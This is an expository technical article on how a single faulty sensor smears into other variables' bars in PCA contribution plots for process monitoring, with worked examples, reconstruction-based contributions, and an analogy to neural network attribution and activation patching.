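# Smearing in Multivariate Fault Attribution and What It Implies for Neural Network Attributions

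## Contribution plots and neural network attributions: the background

A contribution plot is a bar chart that engineers consult when a monitoring system raises an alarm at a chemical plant or a similar industrial process. The alarm is based on a single number computed from many sensors, and the plot divides that number among them, one bar each, so that staff know where to look first. Smearing occurs when a faulty sensor changes the bars of sensors that are working normally, sometimes so much that one of the working sensors has the tallest bar. Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde first reported the effect in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring* (2000), and other chemometricians (specialists in the statistics of chemical data) have since worked out its algebra and proposed corrections.

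People who study neural networks similarly take one output of a network, such as the label it gives a photograph or the next word it predicts, and compute a score for each input or internal part. Each score is meant to show that part's share in the output. Some of the arithmetic is close to that of contribution plots, so it is reasonable to ask whether smearing also affects these scores and whether the same corrections work.

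### Monitoring a plant with principal components

Process computers record temperatures, pressures and flow rates every few seconds, often for hundreds of variables. Traditionally, each variable has its own control chart with an upper and a lower limit, and operators investigate whenever a reading crosses one. This works badly when there are many variables. In *Method of controlling a manufacturing process using multivariate analysis*, a patent from the photographic company Eastman Kodak, Hopkins, Miller and colleagues (1995) consider ten independent variables with limits at two standard deviations. Each stays inside its limits about 95% of the time, so all ten do so only about 60% of the time. A healthy process therefore shows at least one false signal about 40% of the time, and operators soon stop believing the charts.

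Separate charts also miss real faults, because plant variables move together. Kourti and MacGregor (1995), in *Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods*, illustrate this with two quality measurements whose correlation is 0.8. One lot of product is well within the limits on both charts, yet the customer complains about it. The lot breaks the usual relation between the two measurements, which is visible only when one is plotted against the other.

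In the 1990s, the process industries increasingly addressed this problem by modeling the relations between measurements. MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, reason that only a few underlying events drive a process at any time, and that the many measurements reflect those events in different ways. A model with a few dimensions should therefore capture most of normal operation.

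Engineers begin with a reference set of records from periods when the plant ran well, leaving out any period that contains the sort of event they want to catch later. They subtract each variable's average over this set (centring) and divide by its standard deviation (scaling), so that variables measured in different units, such as degrees and bars, become comparable. A reading of 0 then means the average for normal operation, and a reading of 2 means two standard deviations above it. Engineers can choose a different scaling, which gives a different model.

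Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which the scaled data vary most. The first component is the weighted sum of the variables that has the largest variance, given that the squared weights add up to one. Each later component has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier components. The directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue, λ. Engineers keep the first few components, often two or three, and store their weights, called loadings, as the columns of a matrix P.

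A new measurement x, the column of scaled readings at one moment, now splits into two parts. With a prime for the transpose of a matrix and I for the identity matrix,

x = PP'x + (I − PP')x.

The term PP'x is the modelled part, the nearest point to x that the retained components can reproduce. The rest of x is the residual. Two indices summarise this split. The squared prediction error, SPE, is the squared length of the residual. Hotelling's statistic, T², measures how far the modelled part lies from the normal average. It is the sum of t²/λ over the retained components, where t (the score) is the position of x along a component and λ is that component's variance.

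Both indices are fault detection indices of the same form, x'Mx, as Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, set out. Only the matrix M differs:

| Index | M | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| SPE | I − PP' | the variables no longer keep their usual relation to one another |
| T² | PΛ⁻¹P' | the variables keep that relation but lie unusually far from average |
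| Combined index | the two matrices above, each divided by its index's alarm limit, then added | either or both |

Here Λ is the diagonal matrix of the retained eigenvalues. The alarm limits come from the spread of the indices in normal operation. For T² with l retained components, Alcala and Qin use the chi-squared distribution with l degrees of freedom. For SPE they use a rescaled chi-squared distribution, g·χ²(h), with g = θ₂/θ₁ and h = θ₁²/θ₂. In these formulas, θ₁ is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues and θ₂ is the sum of their squares. With a 99% limit, about one normal measurement in a hundred raises an alarm.

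Two sensors with correlation 0.8 illustrate this. The eigenvalues are 1.8, for the direction in which both readings rise together, and 0.2, for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. If the model keeps only the first direction, then SPE = ½(x₁ − x₂)² and T² = (x₁ + x₂)²/3.6, with 99% limits of about 1.33 and 6.63. The measurement (2.5, 2.5) has an SPE of zero because it follows the normal pattern, but its T² of 6.9 is over the limit because it is too far from the mean. The measurement (1.5, −1.5) has a T² of zero and an SPE of 4.5, far over the limit, although neither reading is unusual on its own.

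### From an alarm to a sensor

That last alarm has at least two explanations. The process may be at (−1.5, −1.5), which is normal, while the first sensor reads 3 units too high, or it may be at (1.5, 1.5) while the second sensor reads 3 units too low. Both produce the same measurement and therefore the same SPE. In a larger plant, the other sensors often help to decide between such explanations, but the SPE alone cannot, since it is one number.

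The formula for the index also doesn't divide neatly between sensors. Multiplied out, the SPE of the two-sensor model is ½x₁² − x₁x₂ + ½x₂². At (1.5, −1.5), each squared term equals 1.125, and the middle term, which depends on both sensors, equals 2.25, half of the total. Any index x'Mx contains such shared terms when M has non-zero entries off its diagonal, and any rule for dividing them among the sensors is partly a convention. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, note that different authors arrived at different formulas for this reason.

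Contribution plots appeared in two places at about the same time in the early 1990s. One was Kodak, where the difficulty of tracing an alarm to its source became known as the "missing link" of multivariate quality control. Miller, Swanson and Heckler (1998) used the term in *Contribution plots*, the journal version of work they had presented at a conference in 1993. The Kodak patent, filed in December of that year, describes the method's use on photographic emulsion, which the company made by pumping silver nitrate and salt solutions into a heated, stirred kettle. The model had 27 variables and ten components and was based on 230 batches.

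Hopkins and colleagues picked the batch with the highest T² and traced that value back to the variables in two steps. T² is a sum with one term per component, so they drew a bar for each component and found that the first two stood out. The score on the first component is also a sum, in which each variable contributes its reading times its loading. Six variables had large bars, four describing the silver concentration and two the salt supply. The loading alone is not enough to identify such variables, because it describes how a variable behaves across the whole reference set, and a variable with a large loading may be ordinary in the batch being examined. Nomikos, whose method Westerhuis and colleagues also describe, later went from T² to the variables in one step by summing over the components.

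SPE needs no intermediate step, because the residual already has one entry per variable. The Kodak patent plots these entries with their signs. Later papers usually square them so that the bars add up to the SPE. This squared residual is the classic contribution, also called the complete-decomposition contribution.

Contribution plots also originated at McMaster University in Canada, where MacGregor, Jaeckle and colleagues (1994) developed similar diagnostics on a simulated reactor for low-density polyethylene. MacGregor and Kourti use the same reactor to show a full diagnosis. Deposits gradually foul the second zone of the reactor, and both T² and SPE cross their limits at the onset, before any laboratory result on the product is available. In the contribution plot for the first alarm, the tall bars are for the temperature of the mixture leaving zone 2 and the temperature of the coolant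 entering that zone's jacket. From these two variables, an engineer will suspect poor heat transfer and then fouling.

In this example, isolation identifies the affected variables, the two temperatures, and diagnosis finds the physical cause, fouling. The plot helps only with isolation, and the engineer needs knowledge of reactors to make the diagnosis. MacGregor and Kourti note that the plots narrow the search for a cause but do not identify it. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues add that PCA models correlation, not causation, so even after a perfect isolation the engineer still has to work out the cause.

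Isolating a fault with contribution plots assumes that the variables with the largest contributions are most likely the faulty ones, as Alcala and Qin state. They also observe that the method became the default without any rigorous analysis of when this assumption holds. The method is still in everyday use. JMP's *Plot Options* (2025), the help page of a widely used statistics package, lists contribution plots and heat maps for both T² and SPE.

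### Feature attribution

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and sends the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. A large network has too many weights for anyone to work out why it gave a particular answer by reading them.

Feature attribution gives each input of a model, such as a pixel, a word or a sensor reading, a score meant to show how much it contributed to one output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, groups the methods by technique. Some change the inputs and record how the output changes. Others compute the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in each input. A third group fits a simple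 linear model to the network's behaviour near the input in question and takes the scores from its coefficients.

Occlusion, the oldest of the methods that change the input, covers one patch of an image with a grey square and uses the resulting change in the prediction as the patch's score. The grey square is a baseline, a reference that the method compares with the actual input. Many methods need a baseline, and the scores depend on which one is used. For example, a black patch in a photograph differs greatly from a white baseline but not at all from a black one. In plant monitoring, the baseline is the average of normal operation, though engineers seldom call it a baseline. After centring, it is the zero vector, where every index x'Mx equals zero.

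For a model that adds up weighted inputs, each input's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Dividing this difference is harder when inputs interact. Suppose the output is the product of two inputs, 2 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. The output is 6, and setting either input to zero removes all of it. If each input's score is the amount removed, both inputs get 6 and the scores add up to 12. Methods such as integrated gradients and Shapley values follow rules that make the scores add up to the difference in output, and here both give each input 3. This equal split is a convention for dividing the shared term, much like the conventions for x₁x₂ in the SPE.

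Engineers use attribution scores to choose a model's inputs, to find bugs in it, and sometimes to persuade users to trust it. They also use them in chemical plants in place of contribution plots. *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (2023) uses a network to classify plant faults and treats the variable with the highest average SHAP value (an estimate of the Shapley value) as the root cause. For both faults examined, this variable was the known root cause. The paper calls this root cause analysis, but the process monitoring term is isolation, since the result is the name of a variable. The two correct cases are encouraging, but they are too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

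### Circuits and activation patching

Attribution methods can also score components inside the network, such as neurons, layers or attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a text). A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour.

Activation patching is a common way to find the members of a circuit. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a component produces on a given input. For example, to study how a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", researchers run the model on that sentence and store all its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Italy is", which it completes with "Rome". Next, they repeat the Italian run but overwrite one component's activation with the value stored from the French run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that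 component has something to do with which country the sentence is about, and the size of the shift is its score. They repeat this for every component of interest. The activation from the French sentence acts as the baseline, as the grey square does in occlusion.

Safety researchers want such scores because a model's behaviour in tests may not reveal how it reaches its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced internal mechanisms in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By February 2026, Anthropic was using the technique to inform release decisions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs, which map the internal features that led to one output, among the tools of its alignment assessment. This part of pre-release testing looks for misbehaviour such as sabotage, and Anthropic called the use of attribution graphs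 in it experimental. Even in experimental use, a graph that gives large shares to the wrong features could misdirect such an investigation, as a smeared contribution plot can send a technician to a healthy sensor.

### The question both practices share

In all these cases, someone divides a total among interacting parts and treats the largest share as a clue to the cause. Does the largest share go to the part responsible?

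How far an answer from chemometrics applies to neural networks depends on how similar the methods are. *ABIGX* (2023) shows that, for fault detection with PCA, the contribution plot is identical to integrated gradients with a particular choice of baseline. The similarity between contribution plots and activation patching is only an analogy, because a classic contribution plot redistributes a number that the monitoring system has already computed, whereas patching intervenes in the network and runs it again.

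The word "responsible" also means different things in the two fields. In a plant, a fault is an abnormal change in one or more measured variables, and a variable is innocent if the fault did not change it. An engineer can often check this by testing the sensor. When a network labels a photograph, nothing has broken, so "innocent" needs a definition before anyone can say that a score is wrong. A pixel might be innocent because the output does not depend on it, or because it has no statistical association with the correct label. A network may use a pixel that is unrelated to the label because it helps to cancel noise in neighbouring pixels. A high score for that pixel is an error under the second definition but not the first.

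## How a fault in one variable spreads to the scores of others

Smearing occurs even when the model is correct and the sensors are free of noise. It comes from the arithmetic that turns readings into residuals, so a few lines of algebra can predict which fault-free variables' scores will change, and by how much.

### Compression and expansion

Monitoring software computes the modelled part of a measurement, PP'x, in two steps. It first compresses perhaps fifty readings into two or three scores, t = P'x. It then expands the scores into a full set of modelled readings, Pt. Each score is a weighted sum of all the readings, so one abnormal reading shifts the scores. This changes the modelled readings of other variables too, and therefore their residuals.

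Van den Kerkhof and colleagues call this compression and expansion the fundamental cause of smearing. In *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017) make the related point that the calculation has to recover many variables from a few scores, which do not hold enough information to determine them.

Written out for variable i, the residual is

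eᵢ = mᵢᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ mᵢⱼxⱼ, where j runs over all the other variables.

The weights are

mᵢᵢ = 1 − Σₗ pᵢₗ² and mᵢⱼ = −Σₗ pᵢₗpⱼₗ.

Here pᵢₗ is the loading of variable i on component l, and the sums over l include only the retained components. These weights are the entries of I − PP', the matrix M of the SPE. A diagonal entry multiplies the variable's own reading, and the off-diagonal entries in the same row multiply the other variables' readings.

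Suppose that sensor j reads f units too high. The residual of variable i changes by mᵢⱼf, so the fault affects the residual of a fault-free variable i whenever the off-diagonal entry mᵢⱼ is not zero. The matrix is symmetric, so a fault in j changes the residual of i as much as an equal fault in i would change the residual of j. All the off-diagonal entries are zero only if the model reproduces some variables perfectly and the rest not at all. The SPE is used to test whether the variables keep their usual relation to one another, and with such a model it would no longer do so.

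### Two ways of dividing the index

In *Analysis and generalization of fault diagnosis methods for process monitoring*, Alcala and Qin sort the existing contribution formulas into three general methods. Two of them, complete and partial decomposition, split the index into shares that add up to its value.

Complete decomposition uses the square root of M, the symmetric matrix R for which RR = M. The index x'Mx equals the squared length of Rx, so each variable can receive one squared entry:

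complete-decomposition contribution of variable i = ((Rx)ᵢ)².

For the SPE, M is a projection. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so R is M itself and the contribution is the squared residual, eᵢ². For T², R has the same form as M but with the square roots of the eigenvalues in place of the eigenvalues.

Partial decomposition multiplies each reading by the matching entry of Mx:

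partial-decomposition contribution of variable i = xᵢ(Mx)ᵢ.

For the SPE this is xᵢeᵢ, the reading multiplied by its residual. It can be negative because the reading and the residual may have opposite signs. For T², it is the one-step formula that Nomikos introduced.

Both formulas contain a weighted sum of all the variables, so both smear. The partial version also multiplies this sum by xᵢ, which reduces smearing for a variable near its average and removes it for one exactly at its average.

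### Three sensors, one fault

In a simple example, a model of three sensors has one component, with loadings 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The readings are centred but keep their original units, so the sensor that varies most can dominate the component. Sensor 1 reads 7 units too high and the other two read exactly their averages, so the centred measurement is x = (7, 0, 0).

Compression gives a single score, 6/7 × 7 = 6. Expansion multiplies this score by the three loadings, and subtraction gives the residuals:

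| | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 (innocent) | Sensor 3 (innocent) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 7 | 0 | 0 | |
| Modelled reading | 5.14 | 2.57 | 1.71 | |
| Residual | 1.86 | −2.57 | −1.71 | |
| Complete-decomposition contribution | 3.45 | 6.61 | 2.94 | 13 |
| Partial-decomposition contribution | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The SPE is 13. In the classic contribution plot, sensor 2 has the tallest bar, nearly twice as tall as the faulty sensor's, so a technician who trusted the plot would test sensor 2, which is healthy.

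This happens because all three readings are high in the normal state closest to this measurement. Sensor 1 is 1.86 above its value in that state and sensor 2 is 2.57 below, so sensor 2 is further off even though it has no fault. The residual must also be perpendicular to the loadings, which here means 6e₁ + 3e₂ + 2e₃ = 0. A residual in sensor 1 alone would break this equation, so at least one sensor without a fault must also have a residual.

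A larger fault does not help. Every squared residual grows with the square of the fault, so a reading of 70 makes all three bars a hundred times taller and leaves their order unchanged. Alcala and Qin give the general condition for a fault that leaves all the other readings at their averages. The classic plot is certain to rank the faulty variable j first only if mⱼⱼ is at least as large as the absolute value of every other entry in its column of M. Here is the matrix for the three sensors, multiplied by 49 to clear the fractions:

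| | Fault in sensor 1 | Fault in sensor 2 | Fault in sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on residual 1 | 13 | −18 | −12 |
| Effect on residual 2 | −18 | 40 | −6 |
| Effect on residual 3 | −12 | −6 | 45 |

Only the first column fails the condition, because 18 is larger than 13. With this model, the classic SPE plot correctly identifies sensor 2 or sensor 3 when either fails alone. It identifies the wrong sensor when sensor 1 fails, because sensor 1 dominates the component and the model can reproduce most of a deviation in it.

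With some models, the contributions rank the variables in the same order regardless of which one is faulty. Alcala and Qin describe a model that keeps two components of three variables, which leaves a single direction for the residual. The classic contributions are then always proportional to the squared loadings of the discarded component. If variable 1 has the largest squared loading, it has the largest contribution even when the fault is in variable 3. T² has the same weakness when the model keeps only one component. In the three-sensor example, the classic contributions to T² are always in the ratio 36 : 9 : 4, so sensor 1 ranks first even if sensor 3 is faulty.

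Partial decomposition gives the right answer in the table, 13, 0 and 0, but the two zeros arise only because the fault-free sensors are exactly at their averages, which they seldom are in a running plant. Suppose sensor 2 reads −1, an ordinary value for it. Its partial contribution is 0.82 without a fault but 3.39 when sensor 1 reads 7, although sensor 2 has not changed. If sensor 2 reads +1 instead, its contribution falls from 0.82 to −1.76 under the same fault. Sensor 1 still has by far the largest contribution in both cases, at 15.6 and 10.4, so the smearing does not hide the faulty sensor here.

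Westerhuis and colleagues argue that a negative contribution needs no separate explanation. They take two variables with loadings 0.8 and 0.6 and compare several measurements with the same T², 8.42. When both readings follow the normal pattern, the contributions are 5.38 and 3.02. As the second reading falls and the first rises to keep T² constant, the second contribution shrinks, reaches zero when its reading is zero, and then turns negative. Since the total is fixed, the first contribution grows by the same amount. This is reasonable if the first variable is the faulty one, but they concede that the second might also be abnormal.

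The third general method, the reconstruction-based contribution, gives 13, 8.1 and 3.2 for the three sensors, so it ranks the faulty one first but also smears. *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) reports the same pattern in a simulation with 15 variables and a bias in the seventh sensor. The method identified that sensor but also gave high contributions to four others.

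### A temperature that stayed on target

Westerhuis and colleagues introduced the problem with an example from an industrial batch process, which makes a product in separate runs. Three measurements describe its heat source and are highly correlated in normal runs: the jacket temperature, the coil temperature and the supply pressure. Westerhuis and colleagues built a two-component model from 45 normal batches and then constructed an artificial batch to test it.

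For the first half of this batch, all three variables follow their averages exactly. Halfway through, the jacket temperature and the pressure jump. By construction, the coil temperature follows its average to the end, so it has no fault and its residuals should be zero throughout. Instead, they become large towards the end of the batch.

The jacket temperature and the pressure also have residuals in the first half, before anything has happened to them. This is smearing over time, since a physical disturbance can't affect earlier measurements. It arises because the model treats a whole batch as one measurement. Each variable at each moment has its own column, and the calculation compresses all these columns into two scores. A jump at the midpoint changes both scores, and expansion then spreads the change over the whole batch, including the part before the jump.

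Westerhuis and colleagues partly solve this problem by calculating the residuals as if the batch were still running. At each moment, the software uses only the readings up to that point. It fills in the rest of the batch by assuming that every variable will keep its current distance from its average trajectory, then computes the scores and keeps only the residuals for the current moment. Later readings can no longer affect earlier residuals, and the residuals in the first half of the example drop to zero.

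They also tried both calculations on a simulated batch of synthetic rubber, with nine variables recorded at 200 time points. An impurity entered the feed halfway through the batch. The plots from the two calculations had a similar scale and shape, but the running calculation showed more clearly when the fault began.

The coil temperature still has large residuals after this correction, because its readings go into the same scores as the readings of the two faulty variables at the same moment. Westerhuis and colleagues say that their method does not solve smearing between variables. They advise engineers to concentrate on the first high residuals and distrust later ones, since the model no longer describes the process once a fault has broken the normal relations. This shortens the period an engineer needs to study, but even the first high residuals can include some from variables that have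 no fault.

Continuous processes have no fixed batch to unfold, and engineers usually model each moment separately. Faults still smear between variables in these models, but smearing over time does not occur in this form.

### Correlation and the number of components

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues identify two things that determine how far a fault spreads. The first is how correlated the variables are in the normal data. Variables that rise and fall together tend to have similar loadings, so the products pᵢₗpⱼₗ add up instead of cancelling, and the off-diagonal entry between them is large. The second is the number of components retained, because each one adds a term to every weight.

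Four scaled sensors in two pairs show both effects. Let the correlation be 0.9 within the first pair, 0.7 within the second and zero between the pairs. The first component is then the shared movement of sensors 1 and 2, and the second is the shared movement of sensors 3 and 4. The third is the difference between sensors 3 and 4, and the fourth is the difference between sensors 1 and 2. If sensor 3 reads f units too high and the others are at their averages, the classic contributions to the SPE are:

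| Components retained | Sensors 1 and 2 | Sensor 3 (faulty) | Sensor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | f² | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | f²/4 | f²/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two components, the natural choice for these data, the fault spreads only to the correlated sensor. Sensors 3 and 4 have equal bars, so the plot does not show which one is faulty. The bars would still be equal if the correlation between these sensors were 0.3, because the weights depend on the loadings, which are equal within this pair at any positive correlation. The link between correlation and smearing is therefore a tendency, as Van den Kerkhof and colleagues present it, and correlation alone does not determine the amount of smearing.

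With a single component, only the faulty sensor has a bar, but the model leaves the normal shared movement of sensors 3 and 4 in their residuals. This raises the normal variance of each residual from 0.15 to 1, which makes a small fault easy to miss. With three components, the model reproduces sensors 3 and 4 completely, so the fault disappears from the SPE and is visible only in T², where the classic contributions are 1.68f² for sensor 3 and 0.28f² for sensor 4.

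Van den Kerkhof and colleagues measured the effect of model size in a simulation where three hidden sources plus noise drove six variables. They built models with two, three and four components from 2,000 normal samples. For each fault size, they then generated 3,000 faulty samples and counted how often the faulty variable had the largest contribution. For faults in one sensor, reconstruction-based contributions to the SPE did best with three components, the number of hidden sources. They describe this result as typical of the other formulas.

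In practice, nobody knows the true number of sources. Engineers choose the number of components by rules meant to describe normal data well or detect faults, and Van den Kerkhof and colleagues remark that researchers rarely, if ever, consider how this choice affects fault isolation. Two engineers with the same data and the same alarm could therefore reasonably choose different models and suspect different variables. *Analysis of smearing-out in contribution plot based fault isolation* (2013), the journal version of the work, extends the finding to partial least squares, a related method also common in process monitoring.

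### Smearing and propagation

A tall bar over a second or third variable can come from propagation rather than smearing. Pipes, heat exchangers and control loops connect the parts of a plant, so a disturbance in one place can change temperatures and flows elsewhere. A contribution plot that highlights these variables is correct, because the fault has changed them.

The simulated rubber batch of Westerhuis and colleagues is a case of propagation. When an impurity entered the reactor, the contributions of the reactor, cooling water and jacket temperatures were all high. In the recorded trajectories, the reactor temperature dropped briefly, and the temperatures in the cooling system then rose above normal because the controller was compensating for the drop. The high contributions therefore reflected real changes in all three temperatures. The underlying cause was the impurity, which slowed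 the reaction and was not among the measured variables.

Control loops can also make a fault show up in a different variable from the one where it began. In *Fault Detection and Identification Using a Novel Process Decomposition Algorithm*, Luna Villagómez and Mahalec (2024) follow several faults through the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a benchmark. In one of them, the temperature of the water entering the condenser's cooling system changes suddenly. The controllers bring most variables back to normal, but the cooling water valve stays further open than usual for as long as the fault lasts. Isolation should flag the valve's position as abnormal even though the valve works properly, and diagnosis then has to explain why it is open.

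Another of these faults changes the ratio of two reactants in a feed stream. The first variable to deviate is the pressure in the stripper, a column that removes unreacted material from the product. The disturbance then passes to the feed mixing zone, where a controller reacts to hold the composition steady, then to the reactor and finally the separator. Luna Villagómez and Mahalec traced this route by dividing the plant into four blocks, each with its own PCA model, and comparing when the alarms went off. Separate models also limit smearing, because a fault can smear from one block to another only if both models include the faulty variable. It can still smear within a block.

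With a single model of the whole plant, the two effects are much harder to separate. In *Root Cause Diagnosis of Process Faults Using Conditional Granger Causality Analysis*, Chen, Yan and colleagues apply a T² contribution plot to the same change in reactants. The 20 variables with the largest contributions are all outside their control limits, which they attribute to smearing. Yet they also explain how the recycle stream and the feedback controllers spread this fault to many variables. Some of the 20 contributions must therefore be due to propagation, but the plot alone does not show how many.

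Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test on all 20 variables to see which ones help to predict which others. The test identified four possible root causes, none of them correct. They suggested that the redundant candidates were one of the reasons. When they then kept only the strongest links, they found the right variable. They recommend starting from an isolation method that avoids smearing.

Even a perfect method of that kind would not remove propagation. In *Root cause analysis in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, He, Chen and Yang trace the affected variables back to the cause using a graph drawn from knowledge of the process. Its arrows show which variables raise or lower which others. They then search for the starting point that best explains the variables already isolated.

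The simplest way for an engineer to check for smearing is to look at the readings themselves. Westerhuis and colleagues recommend plotting each suspect variable against its normal trajectory after consulting the contributions. If a variable has a large contribution but its reading has not moved, as with the coil temperature, smearing is the likely explanation. If the reading has clearly left its normal trajectory, the fault has reached that variable. Timing can also help, because smearing appears in the same calculation as the fault, whereas material and heat take time to move through a plant.

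The check is least reliable for faults that only a multivariate model can detect, such as the 3-unit error in the earlier two-sensor example.

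## Reconstructing one variable at a time

A classic contribution compares a reading with its modelled value, which a faulty sensor may already have shifted. Fault reconstruction instead changes the suspect reading and recomputes the index. Dunia and Qin (1998), in *A unified geometric approach to process and sensor fault identification and reconstruction*, picture this as sliding the measurement towards the PCA model along the direction in which the fault acts. If the suspect is sensor 3, only the third reading is changed, until the index is as low as possible. The software tries each variable in turn.

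This gives a correction for every variable, but *ABIGX* points out that the size of a correction is not itself a contribution to the index. Alcala and Qin therefore use the amount by which the correction lowers the index, which they call the reconstruction-based contribution (RBC).

### The best correction

Suppose the software subtracts an amount f from the reading of variable i and leaves the others alone. The index x'Mx becomes

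x'Mx − 2f(Mx)ᵢ + f²mᵢᵢ,

where mᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of M. As f varies, this traces an upward-opening parabola. Its lowest point is at

f = (Mx)ᵢ / mᵢᵢ,

and putting this value back into the expression shows how far the index has fallen:

RBCᵢ = (Mx)ᵢ² / mᵢᵢ.

For the SPE, (Mx)ᵢ is the residual, so the RBC is the classic contribution divided by mᵢᵢ. In the three-sensor example, where sensor 1 reads 7 units too high and the others are at their averages, the results are:

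| | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 (innocent) | Sensor 3 (innocent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Classic contribution | 3.45 | 6.61 | 2.94 |
| mᵢᵢ | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Best replacement for the reading | 0 | 3.15 | 1.87 |
| SPE after the replacement | 0 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| RBC | 13 | 8.1 | 3.2 |

The faulty sensor now ranks first. Only 27% of a deviation in sensor 1 appears in its own residual because the model reproduces the rest, and dividing by 0.27 compensates for this. The RBCs add up to 24.3, although the SPE is 13. Each RBC comes from a separate calculation that attributes the whole fault to one variable, so the RBCs are not shares of a total.

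The replacement value is −Σⱼ mᵢⱼxⱼ / mᵢᵢ, where j runs over the other variables only, so it does not depend on the reading it replaces. In effect, the software treats the suspect reading as missing and estimates it from the rest. Qin (2003), in *Statistical process monitoring*, presents fault reconstruction as an extension of an older method for replacing missing values. If the suspect is the only faulty sensor, a fault of any size leaves the estimate unaffected. If the suspect is healthy, the estimate uses the faulty reading, which is why sensor 2 gets a replacement of 3.15 when it should read 0.

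Dividing by mᵢᵢ also helps with a second problem. Alcala and Qin observe that classic contributions differ between variables even in normal operation, so a fault in a variable whose bar is usually short may have to be very large before that bar becomes the tallest. RBCs for T² all average exactly 1 in normal operation. For the SPE, the averages are equal if the discarded components all have the same variance, but can differ otherwise.

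The formula fails when mᵢᵢ is zero. Pan, Dong and Qin (2015), in *Fault Diagnosis Using Concurrent Projection to Latent Structures*, note that the variable then has no RBC, because changing it cannot alter the index. This happens to sensors 3 and 4 in the earlier four-sensor example when the model keeps three components and reproduces both sensors completely.

Reconstruction also offers a way to choose the number of components with fault isolation in mind, which engineers rarely consider when making that choice. Dunia and Qin define the unreconstructed variance as the part of a variable's normal variation that reconstruction fails to recover, and look for the model that keeps it small. In the four-sensor example, sensor 3 has a variance of 1. With one component, the model has no information about this sensor, so its best estimate is the average and the unreconstructed variance is the full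 1. With two components, the model estimates sensor 3 from sensor 4, and the unreconstructed variance falls to 0.6. With three, reconstruction is impossible. The criterion therefore selects two components, which is the natural choice for these data.

### A guarantee for one faulty sensor

Alcala and Qin proved that RBC ranks the right variable first in a simple case, which they published at a conference in 2008 and in a journal article the following year. Let variable j be off by f and let every other reading be exactly at its average. Then

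RBCⱼ ≥ RBCᵢ for every other variable i.

The classic contribution has no such guarantee.

This is true because setting variable j back to its average returns the whole measurement to the average, where the index is zero, so the RBC of variable j is the entire index. Changing any other variable cannot lower the index by more than that, because the index is never negative.

Alcala and Qin's own proof uses the entries of M. With only variable j off its average, the formula gives

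RBCⱼ = mⱼⱼf² and RBCᵢ = mᵢⱼ²f² / mᵢᵢ,

so the theorem holds if mᵢⱼ² ≤ mᵢᵢmⱼⱼ. The matrix M is positive semidefinite, which means that v'Mv is never negative for any vector v. The two-by-two block formed from rows and columns i and j must then be positive semidefinite too, and its determinant, mᵢᵢmⱼⱼ − mᵢⱼ², cannot be negative. This is the required inequality.

Neither argument uses any other property of M, so the result holds whether or not M comes from PCA, however many components the model keeps and however well it describes the process. The result covers the SPE, T² and the combined index, and Pan and colleagues apply it to models that also include measurements of product quality.

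Positive semidefiniteness does not guarantee the condition that the classic SPE plot needs, and in the three-sensor example that condition fails for sensor 1. The condition for RBC holds in the same example. When the matrix is multiplied by 49, the entry linking sensors 1 and 2 is −18 and their diagonal entries are 13 and 40. The square of the linking entry, 18² = 324, is less than the product of the diagonal entries, 13 × 40 = 520.

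The theorem says nothing about how far ahead the faulty variable will be. An innocent variable's RBC, as a fraction of the faulty one's, is

mᵢⱼ² / (mᵢᵢmⱼⱼ).

This fraction is 62% for sensors 1 and 2, 25% for sensors 1 and 3, and 2% for sensors 2 and 3. It is the same whichever of the two sensors is faulty, and a larger fault does not reduce it. An engineer can therefore calculate it for every pair before any fault occurs and see which pairs will be hard to tell apart on the plot.

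*Weighted Reconstruction-Based Contribution for Improved Fault Diagnosis* explains that other directions usually contaminate the estimate along any one direction. The sensors' axes are perpendicular in the space of measurements, but the index depends only on their projections into a smaller space, which are generally not perpendicular. The paper proposes weighting the reconstruction-based contributions (RBCs) to reduce this smearing.

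The same geometry connects RBC with methods that use the angle between a faulty measurement and each variable's axis. Alcala and Qin show this connection in *Unification of Contribution Analysis for Process Monitoring*, and also show that both kinds of method are guaranteed to identify the faulty sensor when the fault is large and affects only one sensor. If the measurement and a variable's axis are both multiplied by the square root of M, the squared cosine of the angle between them is the variable's RBC divided by the index. For a fault in one sensor alone, the angle to that sensor's axis is zero, so the squared cosine is 1, its maximum.

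### When the guarantee permits a tie

The theorem's "at least as large" leaves room for ties, and with some models every variable ties. Suppose the model discards only one component, with loadings q. Then M = qq', and for any measurement

RBCᵢ = (qᵢ · q'x)² / qᵢ² = (q'x)².

The loading of variable i cancels out. Every variable with a non-zero loading gets the same RBC, equal to the whole SPE.

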